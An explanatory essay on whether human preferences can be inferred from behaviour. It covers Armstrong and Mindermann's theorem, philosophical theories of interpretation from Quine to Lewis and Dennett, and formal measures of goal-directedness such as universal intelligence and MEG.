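The reversed Ann wants to be late and thinks going for the tram would make her late. She takes the bus because her planner always picks the option she expects to like least.

### Why the wrong explanations are so short

Suppose the shortest program for Ann's whole policy, covering everything she would do in any situation, has 1,000,000 bits.

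1. Any compatible pair gives the policy when the planner is applied to the reward function. If the instruction to do this takes 50 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits, since it would then give a shorter program for the policy.
2. A program for the policy can be turned into a degenerate pair with very little extra code. The indifferent planner only needs an instruction to ignore the rewards and follow the policy. The reward function R_π needs an instruction to check whether an action matches the policy, and the greedy planner needs a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. If all this takes at most 100 bits, each degenerate pair has at most 1,000,100 bits.
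3. Each degenerate pair is therefore within 150 bits of the shortest compatible pair, whichever pair that is.

The reversed pair needs a separate argument. Adding two minus signs turns the sensible pair into the reversed pair, and vice versa, so neither can be more than slightly longer than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version for any programming language in which these conversions add at most c bits. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum, and every pair is within c bits of its reversal.

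They also consider other measures of simplicity. One counts running time as well as length, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower if its planner runs Ann's whole policy again for every action it considers, but about as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code and avoid those repeated runs. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats Ann as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

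### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

These proofs don't rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest. It could be 999,950 bits long, and the degenerate pairs could be slightly longer because they contain it and use it to generate the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem.

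They mainly argue that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people has to specify how large this effect is in each case, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy Anns never make a mistake and the anti-greedy Ann loses exactly 1 at every step.

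They also argue that the policy doesn't already contain this information, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging Ann as well as about Ann. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

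These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. The sensible pair is complex, but so is Ann's policy, and only the difference in their complexity matters. If Ann's brain contains something like a list of wants and a separate procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain the same two parts, and the information about her mistakes would add almost nothing to its length. The failure of the long search for a simple rule is also weak evidence, since nobody has written a complete program for predicting human behaviour either. However, a sensible pair is as short as the policy only if some short rule identifies Ann's mistakes from her behaviour, and nobody has found such a rule.

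The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Changing "best" to "worst" in the planner and flipping the signs in the reward function may add no bits. If so, the observer cannot use simplicity to decide whether Ann wants to be on time or late.

Occam's razor is still useful in physics, although a similar ambiguity arises there. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they could instead use an empty set of initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Both divisions predict those events, and physicists who want to know what would happen under different conditions can often create those conditions and see. Such experiments wouldn't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what Ann would do under any conditions and still doesn't know what she wants.

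### The choice of programming language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. The observer would then choose the sensible pair, but only because the designer had built the answer into the language.

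The invariance theorem, the usual reply to worries about language, states that complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, because each language can simulate the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the choice of language matters less and less per symbol as a data sequence grows, but that the difference in complexity for any particular sequence can be any size.

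Sterkenburg also questions how much simplicity contributes even to prediction. Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence by averaging over a huge class of hypotheses, and many of its supporters see it as a justification of Occam's razor. According to Sterkenburg, the method is reliable because it gives every hypothesis in the class some weight, and it isn't clear that favouring simple ones adds anything. As data accumulate, the hypotheses that predict well gain weight, so the starting weights matter less. But compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so data can't change the relative weights that the choice of language gave them.

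A more natural language might include a built-in model of human psychology. The sensible pair would then be short, but so would the policy and therefore the degenerate pairs. If the language also makes the basic conversions easy, the sensible pair can be at most c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs, and its reversal is still about as short as the sensible pair itself.

### How people read one another

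People constantly infer what others want, often agree on these inferences, and use them to predict what others will do. If Ann complained to her friends about the crowded bus and the tram strike, they would realise at once that she would rather take the tram.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too. If people succeed at inferring preferences and agree with each other, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they haven't learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and later work has proposed some that a machine could use.

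In a 2019 post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong explains why the result seems wrong to many people. Evolution has given humans a kind of empathy machinery, which models other people as human. This makes the sensible explanation of Ann seem simple to them, but a machine without it would need that explanation spelled out in full. Armstrong compares this with explaining thunder, where "Thor is angry" sounds simpler than the theory of electromagnetism but is much more complex, because a full description of Thor would have to include a mind. Armstrong also suggests that people's goals evolved together with their expectations of how people with such goals behave, which would explain why empathy is good at predicting behaviour.

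The friends' successful predictions don't show that the sensible explanation is right, because the reversed one makes the same predictions. It wouldn't help if Ann confirmed their guess, because saying "I'd rather take the tram" is also behaviour. An indifferent planner can produce that sentence as easily as a bus ride, so the friends have to assume that she means it.

However, this objection makes the result less discouraging. If ordinary people agree about easy cases, the missing assumptions are widely shared and small enough for a human brain to hold, so a machine might be able to learn them from people. Agreement about Ann's commute doesn't guarantee agreement about harder cases, as the studies of Americans and Indians and the studies of risky choices suggest.

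### Whether the mechanism could decide

A commenter called Veedrac objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had measured the simplicity of the wrong thing. They had shown that simplicity can't distinguish the pair (p, R) from (−p, −R). In Veedrac's view, this leaves open whether simplicity can distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably gets it wrong.

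Veedrac drew an analogy with a map of a mountain. A program that finds a way downhill on the map is about as complex as one that finds a way uphill on a map with the heights reversed. But a physical object that goes down a real mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs an upside-down mountain. Similarly, two descriptions of a person may be equally simple even though one describes a mechanism that would be much harder to build.

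Armstrong replies that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation of the agent, not a fact about the world. This view needs its own defence. If it is right, the sensible and reversed pairs are two descriptions of the same physical Ann, so the simplicity of her brain can't favour either one.

The theorem answers the objection that simplicity alone can settle preferences, but it covers only what Ann does. Two brains could produce the same behaviour in different ways, so looking inside them might provide new evidence. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win hers. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

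Suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. Both versions call, but someone who reads the code can see that the first wants money and the second wants Bob to win.

That conclusion depends on the names of the variables, because the reader assumes that a number labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so a scientist who studied Ann's brain would first have to work out which patterns of activity represent outcomes and which count as wanting. Information about the mechanism could rule out many explanations, but only with an assumption that connects mechanisms to preferences.

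### Why more environments don't help

In the example of Ann's boss, a new timetable removed the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but only because the observer could assume that Ann followed the softmax formula under both timetables.

If Ann's planner is unknown, a new environment only adds more behaviour to explain. Suppose she switches to the tram when the timetable changes. The indifferent planner still fits if it takes the bus under the old timetable and the tram under the new one, and the greedy planner still fits if Ann gets a reward of 1 for each of these choices. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do under every timetable.

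*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) finds a similar limit in another setting, where a procedure sees an arbitrarily long record of a person, such as their messages and reports of their feelings. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record, but the person prefers a different action in each. The probabilities that the procedure picks the two actions add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the worlds it will be wrong at least half the time. The paper lists reliable declarations of preference, interventions and justified restrictions on the possible worlds as ways to tell the worlds apart. With an unknown planner, interventions don't help, because the policy already includes Ann's response to them. Her declarations help only if the observer assumes they are reliable.

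Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more specific result about people who compare two answers from an AI system. In Xing's model, the log odds that a rater picks the first answer are

η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better the first answer is on careful reflection, β is how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Suppose raters pick the first answer 73 per cent of the time, so that the log odds are 1. The first answer may be better by 1, with β = 1 and no default. It may also be worse by 3, with β = 1 and a default of 4 in its favour. Or the raters may pay no attention (β = 0) and have a default of 1, in which case Δ can be anything. These inattentive raters are a practical version of the indifferent planner.

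Xing proves that any reward function fits any set of comparisons if the defaults can take any value. More comparisons or a larger reward model can't fix this on their own. A prior over rewards can't either, unless something separates reward from attention and defaults. If the observer assumes there are no defaults, any reward function that agrees with the majority on every pair still fits. The data then show which answer is better, but not by how much.

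Other assumptions also exclude only some explanations. A tight limit on regret, like those Kim and colleagues use, excludes the anti-greedy Ann, who loses 1 at every step, but keeps the indifferent and greedy Anns, who lose nothing. When the trams are running and the only options are the bus and the quiet tram, the sensible Ann loses 0.5 by taking the bus. The reversed Ann loses nothing, because she dislikes the quiet tram even more than the bus. A limit of 0.4 would therefore exclude the right explanation and keep its opposite.

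*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes learning how behaviour relates to rewards from tasks whose rewards are already known or can be labelled. This method still requires somebody to know what the person wanted in those tasks.

### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. In their version, the human's behaviour is the "is" and the human's reward function is the "ought".

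Inferring preferences from behaviour has the same structure as Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is", since in both cases the premises don't settle the conclusion without a further premise. But "Ann would rather take the tram" seems to be a statement about Ann's mind, not about what anyone ought to do. A person could accept it and still deny that anybody should help her catch one. The theorem shows that her behaviour doesn't establish this statement, whereas Hume's gap appears when an assistant moves from what Ann wants to what it should do for her. The comparison fits better if there is no independent fact about what Ann wants, because choosing a reward function for her would then already be a decision about how to treat her.

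## Whether there is a fact about what a person wants

If an observer knows everything Ann would do in any situation and still can't tell what she wants, the observer may be missing a fact about her. An assistant would then need better evidence, perhaps from inside her brain. But there may be no fact beyond her behaviour and the way people interpret it, in which case the assistant needs to know how people interpret one another. Philosophers have argued about this since at least 1960, when W. V. Quine raised the same doubt about the meanings of words.

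### Translating without a dictionary

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tries "Gavagai?" in other situations and finds that speakers agree whenever a rabbit is in view. But parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life are also in view then, so the word could mean any of these.

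The linguist could point at the animal twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. To ask this, the linguist must first translate "is the same as". If the local phrase means this, a "yes" suggests that gavagais are rabbits, but if it means "is a stage of the same animal as", a "yes" suggests that they are stages of rabbits. The linguist can offset a change in one translation with a change in another, much as an observer can offset a change in Ann's reward function with a change in her planner.

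Quine concludes that two translation manuals can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of many sentences. He calls this the indeterminacy of translation, and in his view there is no uniquely right manual to find. In a later passage, reprinted in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he writes of meanings that there is "nothing to them, beyond what these fumbling procedures can come up with". Translators try not to credit speakers with absurd beliefs or to produce a grammar too complicated to learn, but no rule fixes how to trade one fault against the other. Quine says their method is empathy, or imagining themselves in the speaker's situation.

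Quine took the same view of beliefs and wishes. He thought that when we say a mouse wants cheese, we imagine being the mouse and put the result into words, which is closer to playing a part than to measuring. He accepted such talk in daily life but left it out of his account of reality, which included only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms.

### The principle of charity

Donald Davidson widened the problem from translation to interpretation, which is working out what a person means, believes and wants all at once. Suppose Ann says "The trams aren't running" on a day when they are. She may wrongly believe there is a strike, or she may use the word "tram" for something else. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas write in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson thinks an interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. Following the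 principle of charity, the interpreter then assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and coherent by the interpreter's own standards. Holding those beliefs roughly fixed, the interpreter can work out what the speaker's words mean. If Ann uses "tram" correctly on every other occasion, the best reading is that she is wrong about the strike.

In later work, Davidson started from preferences. He used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a sentence is as desirable as the news that it is true. News of something already certain is worth 0, and for any sentence S

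P(S) × u(S) + P(not S) × u(not S) = 0

Suppose Ann would be equally pleased to learn that the trams are running or that the bus is half empty, and each piece of news is worth 1. News of a strike is worth −9 and news of a full bus −1. The formula then implies that she gives the trams a 90 per cent chance of running and the bus a 50 per cent chance of being half empty. Davidson showed how an interpreter could use the pattern of her preferences to find out which sentences negate which others. However, in Jeffrey's theory her preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities, so the interpreter still needs charity.

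Charity applies to desires as well. Interpreters have to find Ann's values similar to their own before they can make sense of the remaining differences. Davidson thinks there is no other way to interpret someone, and he argues that a creature nobody could interpret in this way would have no beliefs or values, rather than unusual ones.

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn objects to the claim that charitable interpretation guarantees that people's beliefs are mostly true. If it did, nobody could seriously worry about being wrong about the whole external world, yet philosophers do. An interpreter could avoid this objection by assuming instead that people respond sensibly to the evidence they have, even when it misleads them.

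### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis adopts a similar version of charity. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, his brain and what he would do in other circumstances. He then asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could find this out in practice.

Six principles constrain the answer. Four concern language. For example, Karl's words should get meanings under which he and his listeners generally try to speak truthfully. The other two principles apply even to someone who never speaks:

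- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action has the highest expected utility of those open to him.
- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by our lights, with allowance for his different life.

Lewis makes the allowance precise by requiring a single inductive method I and a single set of basic values V that fit both Karl and ourselves, at least approximately:

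I(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and I(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

If Ann heard a false radio report of a strike, an observer should assume she believed it, because the observer would have believed it too.

These two principles do the work of a behavioural model and a prior. Rationalization supplies the link from desires to behaviour, and Boltzmann rationality is a noisy version of it. Charity about beliefs supplies what Ann expects each option to lead to, and charity about desires makes some reward functions more plausible than others from the start. Applied to the five explanations of Ann's bus ride that her behaviour and simplicity could not separate, the principles give these results:

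| Explanation | Rationalization | Charity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible: she wants a quiet, punctual trip and believes there is a strike | Satisfied | Satisfied, if her evidence pointed to a strike |
| Indifferent: she wants nothing | Satisfied, but only because all options tie | Violated |
| Greedy: she wants only to do whatever she in fact does | Satisfied | Violated |
| Anti-greedy: she wants only to avoid what she in fact does | Violated | Violated |
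| Reversed: she wants to be late and picks what looks worst | Violated | Violated |

Rationalization alone would allow three explanations. Charity rules out two of them, though it may allow another, in which Ann knows that the trams are running and just likes crowded buses. Her history can help show whether she believes in the strike. She probably does if she heard the false report and nothing to contradict it, but probably doesn't if a neighbour told her this morning that the trams were back. Charity can also help with state-dependent utility, where one account gives a strike a probability of 0.5 and another 0.25. If there was a strike on half the days Ann knows about, the first account fits her evidence better.

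Lewis thinks these principles are common-sense platitudes that define the words "belief" and "desire", not guesses about psychology. On his view, anyone who says that the reversed Ann "desires" to be late is using the word to mean something else. If he is right, the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add are already part of what "want" means. An AI system would still need to get those assumptions from somewhere. It would also need a way to settle whose standards to use when applying charity, because if it used its own, it would attribute its own goals to Ann.

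Lewis accepts that some cases have no single answer because no interpretation satisfies every principle. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and Ann, who sets her alarm and then presses the snooze button, may be another. But he denies that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo, which is accurate because no proof could count against it.

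### Patterns seen from a stance

Someone who takes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance towards an object predicts its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act on them. As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if this way of predicting it is useful. For Dennett, there is no further question about whether the object really has beliefs.

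*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that desires are as real as centres of gravity, rather than convenient fictions. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a complete list of 1,000 commutes by bus or tram takes 1,000 bits. If Ann took the tram on only 20 of those days, "the bus, except on these days" takes about 200 bits, because picking out one day in 1,000 takes about ten.

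Dennett illustrates the advantage with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell with two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three comes on, and any other cell goes off. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of perhaps trillions of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell, over and over, or by treating it as a chess player and looking for a good move. The second method is far easier but sometimes fails, because the program may play badly.

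Because such predictions tolerate errors, two patterns can fit the same person. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Suppose that in 100 predictions both are right 85 times, both are wrong 5 times, and each alone is right 5 times, so each has a 90 per cent success rate. Neither can use his misses to improve. Brown may predict Ella's suicide when Jones doesn't, and Jones may be better at predicting what she orders for dinner. Closer study of Ella's brain in her last moments would favour Brown's prediction, but Dennett replies that both interpreters had agreed to treat such details as noise. On this view, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true one.

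Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this understates the problem, because Brown and Jones can disagree about what Ella will do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, by contrast, the rival explanations predict exactly the same behaviour from Ann. Dennett's standard for a real pattern gives no way to choose between them, because the reversed description of Ann is about as short as the sensible one. The intentional stance excludes the reversed description only because anyone who adopts the stance has already decided to treat Ann as rational.

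Dennett accepts that some interpretations are wrong. Suppose someone insists that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and so didn't mean to shoot herself. They then have to invent another fantasy to explain why she believed that, and each addition makes the interpretation less credible. So even if a stance is optional, particular claims made from it can be plainly wrong.

### Desires as causes inside the person

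Many philosophers think desires are inner states that cause behaviour. Clarke defends economists' use of preferences as shorthand for choices, but agrees that ordinary preferences are more than facts about what someone would choose, and notes that people often take them to be the causes of those facts. If desires are inner causes, two people could behave alike for different reasons, like the two poker programs that both call Bob's bet, and an observer who saw only their behaviour would miss a real difference.

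The strongest realist view in Dennett's survey of the debate is Jerry Fodor's. Fodor holds that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought, and that people using everyday psychology observe the effects of these structures through noise. Dennett replies that behaviour can be orderly without a matching structure inside. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, but the bird contains no statement of them. Natural selection could similarly have produced brains that act roughly as if they contained a list of desires. Dennett argues that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

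Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, takes a position between these two. He holds that a desire is a brain state, but that it counts as that desire because of what the state usually does in creatures of the same kind. He gives the analogy of a mass-produced calculator, in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 holds the number 6099241494 because of the role that state usually plays in calculators of that model. In a defective calculator the state may have different effects, but it still means that the register holds that number.

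Suppose scientists find a brain state that makes most people take a tram when they believe one is running. Ann is in this state and has the belief, but she still takes the bus. On Lewis's account she may want the tram, even though the best interpretation of her, considered apart from other people, would be that she doesn't. Most people couldn't be exceptions like Ann, because the desire is defined by the role it usually plays. Lewis also allows that human brains might differ so much that Ann is the only member of the relevant kind, in which case comparing her with others wouldn't help.

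Causes alone don't exclude the reversed Ann. A state that leads people to do what they expect will make them punctual could be a desire to be punctual, but it could also be a desire to be late if those people always choose what looks worst to them. The realist can answer, following Lewis, that a desire is by definition a state that moves people towards its object. Another possible answer comes from *Affect, desire and interpretation* (Williams 2023), which adds positive and negative feelings to the facts that determine which interpretation of someone's desires is correct. Williams wants to explain how one person's desires can be compared with another's, but the proposal would also distinguish the two Anns if the prospect of being late feels bad to one and good to the other. An observer would still need a way to detect the feeling, and Ann's reports of it are more behaviour to interpret.

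### Interpreting people in order to help them

Armstrong goes further than Dennett in holding that preferences are an interpretation, not a fact about the world. He distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people adopt to predict others, from a preference stance, which they adopt to find out which preferences to satisfy. The preference stance treats something as having preferences that it may pursue badly. The best interpretation for one purpose may not be the best for the other. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he thinks it would not be wrong.

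The theorem would rule out a fact about what Ann wants only if nothing besides behaviour and simplicity could determine what she wants. Lewis rejects that premise, since he counts Ann's history, her brain and other people's brains among the facts, and makes the principles of interpretation part of what "want" means. On his account, the superintelligent AI would be mistaken if it concluded that Ann wants to oversleep and sets her alarm for no reason. Armstrong could reply that Lewis has merely written the human stance into a definition. They would then agree about what a machine needs to understand Ann but disagree about whether to call the result a fact.

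The AI researcher Charlie Steiner proposes giving machines the human way of interpreting people, which he calls an artificial intentional stance. He thinks this requires an AI to model the whole world in terms of what it offers a person. Suppose someone wants to eat a strawberry. Steiner thinks a programmer couldn't just let an AI build the most accurate model of the world it can and then add a rule that this person is an agent with desires, because "eat" and "strawberry" are also part of how people see the world. People think of a strawberry as something to pick, buy or eat, and a very accurate physical model needn't contain anything that matches.

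A similar problem affects cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the AI's data come from a human agent, although other things affect the data too. Suppose Ann types "tram" and her phone changes it to "train". An AI looking for the agent that best explains the messages it receives might settle on the combination of Ann and her phone, which seems to want trains.

Steiner argues that training for accurate prediction won't fix this, because it pushes the AI towards its own best model and away from the human one. He also doubts that training it to predict well with little computing power would be enough. People may adopt the intentional stance because it is efficient, but their ideas about psychology have changed over history, so efficiency doesn't determine a single version of that stance. The AI needs information from people about how they understand people, and it has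 to use the resulting model when it plans. Steiner leaves open whether anyone should trust such a model to design surroundings unlike any that people have known.

A realist will object that people misread one another. If all Ann's friends wrongly think she likes buses, a machine that copies their verdict will also be wrong. Steiner can answer that the machine should copy their standards instead. Friends who learned of the false radio report would change their minds, and a machine that interprets as they do should revise its verdict too. This answer fails if the standards are at fault or differ between groups. A realist can say that one group is closer to the truth, but on Steiner's proposal somebody has to choose which group the machine should learn from.

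### What could correct a mistake

Suppose an assistant has concluded that Ann likes buses, when on any ordinary view she would rather take the tram.

| View | Evidence that could correct the assistant | Whether looking inside her brain would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quine | An interpretation that makes dealing with her go more smoothly | It may help to predict her, but it can't choose between interpretations that do equally well |
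| Davidson | More of what she says and does, and what she was responding to | Only if it changes the best overall reading of her |
| Lewis | Her history of evidence, and comparison with other people | Yes, once scientists know what each state usually does in people |
| Dennett | Failed predictions, unless the rival interpretation fails as often | It improves single predictions but can't choose between equally good patterns |
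| Fodor | Evidence about the state that caused her to take the bus | Yes, if scientists can tell what the state represents |
| Armstrong | None until someone has chosen how to interpret her | Only with an assumption about which states count as wanting |
| Steiner | The judgment of people who know the relevant facts | Only as far as people would accept it as evidence of what someone wants |

Even on the views that favour brain evidence, scientists must first learn to interpret it. They might scan volunteers who are about to get something they want and look for a shared pattern, but they have to infer what each volunteer wants from what that person says and does. If the scientists are wrong about a few volunteers, the pattern may still be clear enough to correct the assistant about Ann. But if they had every volunteer's wants reversed, they would interpret the scans in reverse too, and the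 results would agree with their mistaken judgements.

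## Telling which systems have goals and how capably they pursue them

Some researchers have looked for a formula to use instead of human judgement about what someone wants. It would use a system's behaviour and surroundings to calculate how capable the system is, or how likely it is to have a particular goal.

### Ability across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores a system on every task at once. The system sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The intelligence of a policy π is

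Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over the environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simpler environments count for more. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A simple learner that remembers which action paid best after each observation scores higher. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly and gives the environments the same weights as the formula.

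K cannot be computed exactly, so neither can Υ. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that produces the weights.

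The rewards come from the environment, and the formula assumes that the system is trying to earn them, so a high score doesn't reveal what the system wants. Suppose Ann took such a test and one environment gave points for tram rides. If she kept taking the bus, she would score badly there whether she had failed to work out the rule or didn't care about points.

### Ability relative to one goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a single ranking of outcomes and measures how small a target the system hit:

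optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

If Ann's morning can turn out in eight ways and she gets the second best, her optimization power is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. If her preferences were reversed, the same morning would be the second worst, and her optimization power would be only 0.19 bits.

The observer therefore needs the ranking first. Yudkowsky proposes to infer it from part of the evidence, but the inferred goal must improve predictions by more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose 30 flips of a coin produce an irregular sequence of heads and tails. A ranking that puts exactly that sequence first gives the coin 30 bits of optimization power, but writing the sequence down takes about 30 bits, so there is no net improvement in prediction. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" describes the pattern without mentioning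 a goal.

In 2023, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaced the count of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default, such as when the system does nothing. One commenter objected that finding the right default is most of the problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The post discusses a version that uses utilities, measured upwards from the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome to the list, even one that never happens, could then push a system's score towards zero.

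### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by assuming it is rational, as a hypothesis to compare with an alternative. The first hypothesis is that the system is an agent, which plans how to reach a goal, and the alternative is that it is a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by assuming it wants to reach the ground, because that goal wouldn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally short descriptions. A network that plays Go may only react to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

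Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

where each probability on the right is an average over all the agents or devices under consideration.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took a best step, with an error rate unknown to the observer. Under the device hypothesis, it chose its next move from its last move and the contents of the square ahead. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules without errors. The experimenters moved the triangle along chosen paths. In the table, a lower number means the hypothesis predicted the path better.

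| Path | Device: −log probability | Agent: −log probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, almost certainly |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, almost certainly |
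| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, almost certainly |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The calculation still classified the clumsy trip to the blue balloon as an agent's, because that balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. It classified the path that changed direction as an agent's only if it allowed agents to switch goals. Otherwise, the agent figure was 92.1, and the calculation favoured the device hypothesis.

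The results also depend on which goals the observer lists. An onlooker might say the triangle that turned at each wall wanted to avoid walls, but the only goals listed were balloons.

With a more general list of devices, the prior becomes the main problem. If the observer considers every device that a computer could run and favours short programs, some of those devices contain a planner and a goal. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding a planner of fixed length to the program, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises slow programs. But if this prior penalises planning in devices and not in agents, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty on complex goals to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's assumptions.

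### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a goal with random guessing instead of with a device. Their *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π towards a utility function U. For a single decision,

MEG = max over λ of E[log π_λ(a | s) − log(1/k)]

Here π_λ is the softmax policy of someone who wants U and chooses with reliability λ, k is the number of actions, and the average is over the situations and actions that π produces. For longer tasks, we add up the terms for each decision.

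In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. With the best λ, the model predicts exactly this rate, and the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best λ is then half as large.

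Their algorithm adjusts λ until the model policy earns the same average utility as the real one, much as maximum causal entropy methods find the weights of a reward function. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, and the mouse earns 0.6 on average. The model mouse earns 0 at λ = 0, so the algorithm raises λ to 0.69, where the model also earns 0.6. When nobody knows the utility function, the algorithm can also adjust a neural network that represents it. It may then miss the most predictive goal, so the result is only a lower limit.

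MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG on a small windy grid with a cliff and a goal square. MEG fell towards zero as they made a policy act more randomly. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and scored the best policy for each size. Goal-directedness towards the true goal fell, because more policies would reach a large goal by luck. But the score stayed high when the algorithm chose the goal. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true goal did, and it would have been a mistake to treat the most predictive goal as the true one.

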